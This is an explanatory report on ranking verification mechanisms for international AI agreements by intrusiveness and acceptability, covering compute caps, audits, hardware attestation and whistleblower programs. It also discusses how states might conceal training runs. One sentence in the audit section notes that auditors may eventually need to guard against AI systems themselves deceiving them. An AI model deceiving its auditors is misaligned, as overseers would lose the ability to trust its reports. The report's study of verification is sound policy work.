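# Ranking AI verification mechanisms by intrusiveness and acceptability

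## What an AI agreement would need to check, and how checks differ

In an international agreement, verification is any process by which one party checks whether another is complying. States have long verified limits on missiles and nuclear material, and a growing group of researchers and officials is now asking how they might verify limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that limits its AI development while its rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if the two had agreed to nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Good checks can make such an agreement possible, but the openness that proves compliance can also expose secrets or weaknesses, a problem researchers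 call the transparency-security tradeoff.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running large AI models. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of these chips and draws as much power as about 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of such racks, with equipment to cool and power them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

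Training is the process in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a leading model takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, takes roughly 10¹⁴. A trillion answers therefore take about as much computing as one training run, and a billion users reach that total at a thousand answers each. The same data center can handle training, inference, and the experiments and abandoned attempts that precede a final training run. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing.

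Most proposals for verification start from the chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and to hide, while chips are physical objects that a verifier can count, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out. Computing is also measurable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the usual formula:

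operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that peak in use × seconds × number of chips

Knowing that a site exists, or even how many chips it holds, does not tell an outsider whether anyone there has trained a model of a given size. The time needed varies widely between sites. At its planned size, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would have a peak speed of about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 40 percent of that peak, it would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 35 hours. The 25,000 older chips on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 would need about 13 months at the same rate of use. The times are shrinking because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

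### Three example rules

What a verifier has to learn depends on the rule. A cap on training compute forbids any training run above a set number of operations. A verifier can check compliance by measuring the compute used, without knowing what the model can do.

Checking a required test before release is more demanding. States might agree that developers must measure how much a new model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and hold the model back until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. The verifier then needs to know that the developer ran the test properly and that the released model is the one that passed. This requires learning something about the model itself, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

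Under a temporary halt, developers stop training more capable models, and the verifier has to establish that no such training is happening anywhere. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want a government-backed arrangement that can confirm a slowdown is real, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. A halt that also covered research would need checks well beyond chips, since researchers can make progress in code and small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms for that purpose, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

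Verifying that everyone follows a rule does not ensure that the rule achieves its goal. A perfect check on a cap of 10²⁶ operations proves only that nobody exceeded it. Models below the cap could still be unsafe, and as algorithms improve, developers will get more capable models out of the same amount of computing.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Each state is then both a prover, which has to show its own compliance, and a verifier, which has to check the other's.

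*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which organizations that own or use large amounts of AI computing confidentially declare what they own and what they do with it. "Large" means roughly the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which excludes small companies and home computers. Verifiers then confirm two things, that the declared computing matches its declaration and obeys the rules, and that no large undeclared computing exists. If both are true, all large-scale computing in the country complies.

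Suppose A declares twelve data centers and a list of training runs, the largest at 8 × 10²⁵ operations. B must find out whether that run was as small as A reports. A could have understated it or recorded part of it as inference for chatbot users. If the declaration is accurate, B only has to compare the figure with the cap. Under a testing rule, checking compliance would be the hard step, because B would have to examine the model or trust some device or institution to do so.

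A could hide undeclared computing at the twelve declared sites, at a site it never declared, or on a large number of chips scattered over many small sites. For the declared sites, B needs an account of how the chips were used over time. Gaps in that account are serious because a month of unreported work at a site the size of Abilene would come to about twenty times the cap. Big undeclared sites are hard to conceal because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Smaller ones are harder to find, and a list of the best-known sites covers only a modest part of the world's chips. The 13 large American data centers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15 percent of the computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025.

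B can be only about as confident as its weakest check allows. If A wants to cheat, it will do so where B is least likely to notice, so excellent monitoring of declared sites helps B little if B cannot find hidden ones. Baker and colleagues note that A could also break the cap in two pieces that each fall below it, by doing 6 × 10²⁵ operations at a hidden site and another 6 × 10²⁵ in unreported hours at a declared one. They propose that B leave a margin by searching for violations of, say, half the forbidden size.

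How much each of the two tasks matters depends on the rule. If A only had to prove that a particular model had passed a particular test, B could largely ignore undeclared computing, but under a halt it would be B's main worry. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement in a similar way, into stopping anyone from acquiring chips outside the control regime, finding the capacity that is already outside it, and keeping the capacity inside it from escaping. They warn that if dangerous capabilities come to need less computing, more actors will be able to break the agreement, and B will have to look for ever smaller sites.

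### The range of checks

B can make some checks without A's permission. Arms-control specialists call these national technical means. Satellite images reveal large buildings, cooling equipment and power plants. Energy data and trade records give a rough idea of how much computing a country could be running. Intelligence agencies may learn of a hidden site from intercepted messages or from people who work there. Harack and colleagues conclude that these methods give a general picture of a rival's computing but do not reliably show what the chips compute.

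The remaining checks need A's cooperation. A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. In attestation, the hardware issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its location or the software it runs. Off-chip devices, such as network taps and power meters, take measurements from beside the chips. Inspectors can enter a data center to count chips and compare serial numbers. They often work under managed access, a set of rules that lets them answer an agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets. Interviews and whistleblower programs draw on what employees know. Access to the models is the check closest to the technology. It ranges from sending test questions over the internet to working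 as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company.

Some of these tools produce a report, which *Beyond Training* (2026) calls "monitoring". Others show that a report is true, and the paper reserves the word "verification" for these. Two rivals need both, but the easier tools are mostly for monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and technical proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

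### Intrusiveness, assurance and acceptability

A check is intrusive to the extent that it enters the prover's sites, reveals the prover's information, puts foreign equipment in the prover's systems, or monitors the prover continuously. A check can rank high on one of these measures and low on the others. For example, a yearly inspection brings outsiders into the building for a few days, while a power meter records continuously without bringing anyone in.

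Assurance is how confident the verifier can be, after the check, that it would have detected a significant violation in time. Timing matters because if B inspects twice a year and a large site can break the cap in two days, B may learn of the violation only months after A has begun to use the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system from outside, with a little internal information. AAL-2 takes months and adds internal documents and staff interviews. AAL-3 lasts several years and gives auditors full access to the models. AAL-4 is continuous verification that could expose deliberate deception, which the paper calls "treaty-grade". The two upper levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Higher levels give more assurance but are more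 intrusive, because auditors who rely less on the company's word have to see more for themselves.

More effective checks do not always require more invasive access. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of enforcing American export controls on AI chips, both for effectiveness and for the access they require. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive. Checks of export documents are not invasive and score low on effectiveness. Location checks based on signal delay score high on effectiveness without invasive access. The ratings are their own judgment and are not based on empirical tests. For location checks, the ratings concern only where a chip is, so B would still not know whether a chip in its proper place was training a forbidden model.

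Acceptability is whether a state or developer would agree to a check, judged from what it has said, signed, legislated or already allows. A less intrusive check is not always more acceptable. For example, a state might refuse a location check that requires no foreigners on its soil, because its chips would have to respond to servers that the other party trusts. The same state might admit inspectors on terms it knows from nuclear treaties.

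### Four grades of acceptance

Evidence of acceptability comes in four grades, ranked by how hard it is to back out. A public statement is the weakest, since whoever made it can drop it with almost no consequences. Examples are the UN Secretary-General's call in mid-2026 for a global system of AI governance, described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from 1,171 employees of AI companies. Neither commits a government or a company to admit anyone. A bill that a legislature has not yet passed also belongs in this grade.

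A signed voluntary commitment is somewhat stronger, because others can hold the signatory to its text. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made such commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. A signatory that breaks its commitment damages its reputation but normally faces no penalty.

Violating a law or licence condition carries penalties. Avellar and Grunewald note that one American export program requires approved data centers to keep inventory logs of their chips and report twice a year. The operators accept this in exchange for the chips, so the condition is good evidence of what a buyer will tolerate from its supplier, but much poorer evidence of what the United States would tolerate from a rival.

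The strongest grade of evidence is an arrangement in operation, where someone has already let the checker in. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which hardware protections kept a safety evaluation confidential. The strength of such evidence still depends on who gave access to whom, and to what. In this pilot, a company opened one evaluation to a friendly government's institute, which shows that the method can work between partners. For A and B, the strongest evidence would be an arrangement that a government already accepts from a state it distrusts.

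## Theory of the tradeoff between openness and security

Arms control agreements are rare, and in 2016 states spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output, on their militaries. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat this rarity as a puzzle, because rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and avoid the cost of the race.

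Coe and Vaynman think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, secret cheating would be hopeless and neither side would need to trust the other. They argue that states rarely open up that far because of the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

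### How the model works

The model has a prover, which might arm, and a verifier, which might monitor it. In each round the verifier either acts against the prover (by war, sanctions or its own arms buildup) or offers peaceful terms. If the verifier makes an offer, the prover decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A prover that accepts can still start a secret weapons program, which costs *k* and succeeds within the round with probability λ. The prover reveals success at once, because it wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If the program has not yet succeeded, the verifier detects it with probability τ. Opening up raises τ, but can also improve the verifier's prospects in a later conflict and worsen the prover's.

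Without a deal, the prover stays closed and arms, and the verifier may respond with force or with arms of its own. Under a deal, the verifier rewards the prover for restraint and withdraws the reward if it catches the prover cheating. When the verifier has only its own intelligence to rely on, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the surplus from the deal, the value the two states together would lose if it collapsed. W is what the prover could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, V is what it gets if the verifier catches and punishes it, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round compared with the present one. The left side is the largest reward the verifier can offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheating prover forfeits it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that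 will deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

A prover that could arm quickly has to accept closer monitoring, since the verifier has less time to detect it. For example, a hypothetical check with a 10 percent chance each month of detecting a secret project would catch 72 percent of projects that last a year, but only 19 percent of those that last two months. This matters for AI because the largest data centers can finish a major training run in days.

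If the verifier's own intelligence is not good enough, the prover has to open up, and the deal must then also meet a security requirement. The verifier could use what it learns to attack or to arm more effectively, and the prover could expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal fails if these two options together are worth more than the deal. The verifier's option improves as it learns more, which limits how open the prover can safely be. If deterrence requires more openness than that limit allows, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

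If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the verifier would see a violation begin and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. The monitoring would not need to be perfect, because the prover also wants to keep the deal. For AI, this means the huge value of a technological lead does not by itself rule out an agreement. Only one state can arm in the model, but Coe and Vaynman show in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main results hold when both can.

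The severity of the tradeoff depends on the technology and the state. Small, quick activities that resemble civilian ones require more intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which takes place slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. Inspection also does more harm to a state that is secretive or whose army runs the inspected sites.

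### Evidence from past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him and concealed the weapons programs. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the resulting doubt contributed to the invasion of 2003. Because a government may refuse inspectors to protect itself from being overthrown, a refusal is poor evidence of a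 violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked on them. Britain refused inspection, largely because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies the country had. The government feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend the French.

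During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made missile silos easier to count. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 later banned. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

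The INF case is the most persuasive of these, because the same two states negotiated twice over the same missiles and succeeded after redesigning the inspections. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and a new leader might have wanted a deal anyway. Vaynman now gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that both sides must be willing to consider a deal before the technical problem of verification matters at all. The cases show that fear of exposure can block an agreement that both sides have reasons to want, but because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, they don't show how often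 that fear is the main obstacle.

### Applying the tradeoff to AI

AI data centers resemble both the battleships, because the largest sites are slow to build and visible from above, and the aircraft factories, because the same chips can serve chatbot users one day and train a forbidden model the next. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such mixed civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on their work to argue that the harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more a verifier needs to see. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a narrower agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could work even if the balance between openness and security were less than ideal.

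Harack and colleagues expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they examine, with AI-enabled weapons as the main exception. They reach this view on the pessimistic assumption that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. In their account, the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the exposed information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether the prover is complying, and what the verifier's spies already know, since exposing secrets they have already stolen does the prover no further harm.

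Their main example is the location of chips. A verifier that knew where every chip was could count them in person. If the prover's armed forces depended on those chips, however, an enemy could use the same information to choose targets. For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest that both states inspect a shipping container full of chips and seal it, after which the prover could move it anywhere. The verifier would monitor the work inside over a network without knowing where the container was. They call the idea speculative. The monitoring data might reveal the location, and a broken chip might mean taking the whole container back for reinspection. Civilian companies have less reason to hide where their chips are, so they may accept simpler location checks.

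Harack and colleagues treat the level of certainty a verifier needs as a political choice, and note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. Whether the other 20 percent matters depends on what the agreement is for. The uncovered hardware would matter little if the rule concerned safety tests for widely used products, but under a cap on training it could be enough for a large forbidden training run.

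States have accepted very different levels of certainty about compliance with treaties. They worked on verification for decades before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Baker and colleagues point out that states have notoriously violated this convention. Governments that regard AI as decisive for their security are likely to want far more certainty than it offers. Harack and colleagues think that checks on hardware can provide that certainty more easily than checks on people, because states can add hardware checks or make them stricter as needed.

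### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the rule is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if the verifier catches it. With a probability of detection *p*, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G / (G + L)

If G is 6 and L is 4, *p* must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the state will tolerate monitoring that reduces its security by no more than 5.

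| Check | Chance of detection (at least 0.6 needed) | Security cost (at most 5 tolerated) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | 0.3 | 0 | Detects too little |
| Chip registry | 0.5 | 1 | Detects too little |
| Off-chip devices | 0.75 | 3 | Passes |
| Full access to AI labs | 0.95 | 7 | Reveals too much |

Only the off-chip devices pass alone. Full access is the best deterrent, but the state would refuse it.

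Outside observation and a registry might together reach the required detection probability of 0.6, at a security cost of only 1. If their failures are independent, both miss a violation with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the pair detects it with probability 0.65. But their failures may well be related, because chips that never entered the registry could also be in buildings too small to attract attention from above. If observation catches only violations that the registry would have caught anyway, the pair's detection probability stays at 0.5 and the pair fails. Even independence leaves little margin, since the pair reaches 0.6 only if the probability that both checks catch the same violation is at most 0.2, and under independence it is already 0.15.

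The result also depends on L, which depends on politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a cheating state expects a weak response and L falls from 4 to 1, the required chance of detection rises to about 0.86. The devices alone would no longer be enough. Adding the registry would raise the chance of detection to 0.875, which is just enough, but again only if the failures are independent. A government unwilling to punish violations therefore needs more intrusive checks to get the same deterrence.

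### What the four assurance levels can rule out

Nobody has measured such probabilities for AI. The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues offer a substitute by describing what kinds of error and deception an audit could detect.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, through queries; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
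| AAL-2 | Some inner workings of key systems; sample logs; records of computing use; staff | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 | All models and training data; detailed computing accounts; any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
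| AAL-4 | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and facilities at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts have not foreseen |

At AAL-1 the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they gather their own evidence but assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a determined cheat with ample resources. It involves several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

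Brundage and colleagues concede that a very skeptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Rival states are skeptical parties, and the paper suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards might need AAL-4. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The paper roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit and the top two levels several million dollars a year. This fits Coe and Vaynman's assumption that monitoring costs little compared with an arms race.

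In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given large investments soon. They gave three reasons the upper levels were not yet feasible.

The hardest problem is completeness. Auditors have to know that nothing important is missing, and a small change, such as switching off a safety feature, can have large consequences but leave little evidence. According to the paper, auditors will eventually also have to guard against deception by the AI systems themselves. Continuous monitoring is difficult because a company can change a model moments after auditors approve it. The last obstacle is the transparency-security tradeoff, since the records that would settle auditors' doubts are often mixed with trade secrets.

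Some components of AAL-4 already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. There is not yet a way to combine such components into a system that a hostile party would trust and a company could tolerate.

### Whether technology can remove the tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether the prover complies. This would in principle end the tradeoff, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the experience with inspectors in Iraq shows why they might not.

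Much of the technical work on AI verification tries to give this role to a machine, as the INF negotiators did with their missile sensor. The purest version is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement about data without revealing the data. The method still takes a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving a single inference by a fairly small language model took 803 seconds on one AI chip. Harack and colleagues, writing in 2025, considered the method impractical at scale and doubted that it could answer every question that would arise under a treaty. Even a perfect proof about a declared training run would not show whether another run had taken place elsewhere.

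Confidential computing is much cheaper. Protected hardware runs the verifier's tests on the prover's data and releases only the agreed result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on an audit involving Google DeepMind that used this kind of protected environment. Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing organization AVERI, described it as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

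Both sides then have to trust the hardware. The verifier may worry that the prover has altered it, especially if it is on the prover's territory. The prover may worry that it sends out more than the agreed result. Testing does not easily resolve these worries, since each side may suspect the other of tampering during the test. Harack and colleagues therefore propose joint facilities where engineers from both states examine the equipment together. They also point out that a state could be sure of protections built into an advanced chip only by checking how the chip was designed and made, and chip companies guard that information closely. Such a check would put the chipmaker's secrets at risk as well as the AI developer's.

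Human experts could examine what the machines cannot, but their memories can't be erased afterward. Harack and colleagues consider having the experts work at a neutral data center and answer each question only with yes or no. In extreme cases the experts might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues regard as unworkable in most situations.

The tradeoff therefore remains, because the technology replaces a need to trust the other state with a need to trust equipment, though this may still be a good exchange. In the example above, off-chip devices reduce the prover's security by 3, compared with 7 for full access. But their detection rate of 0.75 assumes that they work as intended. If a compromised device detects nothing, the verifier must be at least 80 percent sure that the devices are sound, because 0.8 × 0.75 gives the 0.6 detection rate it needs. The prover will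 refuse the devices if its fear of hidden functions adds more than 2 to its security loss. Harack and colleagues see more hope of meeting both conditions with equipment outside the AI chips, which can use older and simpler components that each state can check for itself.

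## How published studies order the mechanisms

The example in the previous section used invented figures for how much each check exposes. The main studies of AI verification do not measure this, but they sort the checks into groups and comment on how invasive some of them are.

### Four ways to group the checks

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, group ten methods by whose permission the verifier needs. Five require no permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip plants and AI developers need the inspected state's consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need an agreement that includes the major chipmakers. Wasil and colleagues drew up the list from earlier literature and informal interviews with experts,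 and do not present it as systematic.

Whether a method needs permission is a poor guide to how intrusive it is. Financial intelligence needs no permission, but Wasil and colleagues warn that it may be "disproportionately invasive". In a longer list of twelve methods, they add national intelligence services, which they say can infringe on sovereignty. Energy monitoring also counts as needing no permission, but one version uses devices that measure activity on the power grid.

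Baker and colleagues sort mechanisms by where the evidence comes from. Their six layers are security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer must be able to handle every verification task alone, from checking declared computing to ruling out hidden sites. Satellite images cannot do all this, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

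They assessed each mechanism for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. Confidentiality covers part of what makes a check intrusive, but none of the six criteria accounts for the presence of foreigners on the premises. A single layer can also combine very different checks. The off-chip layers, for example, include tracing chips from the factory to their destruction, which requires inspections and perhaps video cameras as well as sensors.

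Harack and colleagues separate unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative ones, in which the prover takes part. They divide the cooperative techniques into on-chip hardware, off-chip hardware and access to personnel. However, they rank agreements rather than techniques, by whether states could verify them under worst-case assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI. They judge that states could verify a joint project with pooled resources today. States could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then.

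*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, contains the newest classification. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, apparently by what the verifier relies on. Shih and colleagues describe the three approaches as complementary and say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

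None of these groupings ranks mechanisms by intrusiveness, which can vary within a group. An oversight-based check could be a short visit or a permanent office, and an off-chip device could record a building's total power use or the data passing between individual chips.

### Rankings by readiness and priority

Some studies rank mechanisms by qualities other than intrusiveness or acceptability. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop. They find that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that securely report their own location would need no visits and might reveal only roughly where they are, but in November 2024 Scher and Thiergart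 thought these were at least two years away. They estimated that a device that could sit beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. States that wanted an agreement quickly might therefore have to accept inspections, which are more intrusive.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, puts monitoring computing resources first because it is the most straightforward. An agreement could compel data centers to hand over their usage logs. The article treats hardware that can attest to its own use as a further step. This order could be reversed if the mechanisms were ranked by how much information they reveal, since logs may contain details of the training process that attestation would hide.

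*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* comes closer to a ranking by intrusiveness. It groups its 28 mechanisms by target, such as covert projects or declared organizations, and sorts each group by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks, including loss of privacy. Because effectiveness also counts, an intrusive mechanism can rank high. Among the twelve mechanisms for declared organizations, resident auditors rank second and records kept for inspectors to request rank tenth. The paper describes such records as easier to introduce and probably more palatable than auditors, but they provide less evidence.

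Agreement among these studies deserves some caution because the field is small. Miles Brundage coauthored both the Baker and Harack studies. Aaron Scher wrote *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and coauthored two of the other studies. Brundage, Scher, Baker and Harack all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. The study by Shih and colleagues shares no author with the others.

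### Scoring the checks

The definition of intrusiveness used so far has four components, and a simple scale can score each of them from 0 to 2.

| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | No contact with sites or staff | Visits at intervals, or meetings with staff elsewhere | Permanent presence |
| Information revealed | What outsiders can already see | Totals, locations or answers to agreed questions | Detailed records, code or models |
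| Foreign equipment or control | None | The prover's chips must answer to the verifier, or the verifier secures a room nearby | Monitoring devices operate inside the site, or the verifier can stop the chips |
| Continuity | Once | At intervals | Without a break |

All scores in the next table are inferences from how the studies describe each check. No study assigned them. The last column gives published remarks that bear on a placement, and "none" means the placement is based only on inference. Checks with the same total are in no particular order.

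| Check | Entry | Information | Equipment | Continuity | Total | Published remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Less intrusive than intelligence services (Wasil and colleagues) |
| Trade and energy records | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Chip registry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Anonymous whistleblower channel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Minimally invasive (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*) |
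| Financial intelligence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Possibly too invasive (Wasil and colleagues) |
| Company records on request | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Probably more palatable than auditors (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*) |
| Location checks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No site access; may show only a rough location (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Staff interviews | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Might expose sensitive information (Baker and colleagues) |
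| Data center inspections to count chips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Invasive if thorough (Wasil and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower program with regular meetings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Inspections of chip plants and AI developers | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Risk to trade secrets (Wasil and colleagues) |
| On-chip attestation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | None |
| On-chip attestation with a remote lock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Risk of hostile use (Baker and colleagues) |
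| Off-chip devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Could conceal tools for spying or sabotage (Baker and colleagues) |
| Resident auditors or embedded evaluators | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Probably less palatable than records (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*) |
| National intelligence | 0–2 | 2 | 0–2 | 2 | 4–8 | Can be unnecessarily invasive (Wasil and colleagues) |

A mechanism can have a high total without causing a large loss of security. A power meter scores high because it is a foreign device that records continuously, even though its readings may reveal little. The scores also depend on the details of each check. Data center inspections score 3 if inspectors only count chips, but Wasil and colleagues would also have them examine activity logs and training records, which would raise the total to 4.

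### Whistleblower programs

Whistleblowers appear twice in the table because the term covers two different programs. Both rely on the large number of people needed to develop a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers. A government hiding a large violation would need many people to stay silent.

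The simpler program offers an anonymous channel and a reward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* models it on the program run by the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe one case in which three people received $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A foreign government could run such a program without the prover's help, so Wasil and colleagues place whistleblowers among the methods that need no permission.

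A channel of this kind may not work in a state that monitors its employees closely and can block their messages. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a stronger program. The prover would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the meeting. Each employee would read the parts of the prover's declaration that concern their own work, on a screen that neither state's representative could see. They could then tell the verifier whether the declaration was accurate, which might expose a violation even if they had never heard of it.

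The program also protects the prover. The two states would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask and what employees may disclose. The prover could later ask its employees whether anyone had pressed them for trade secrets.

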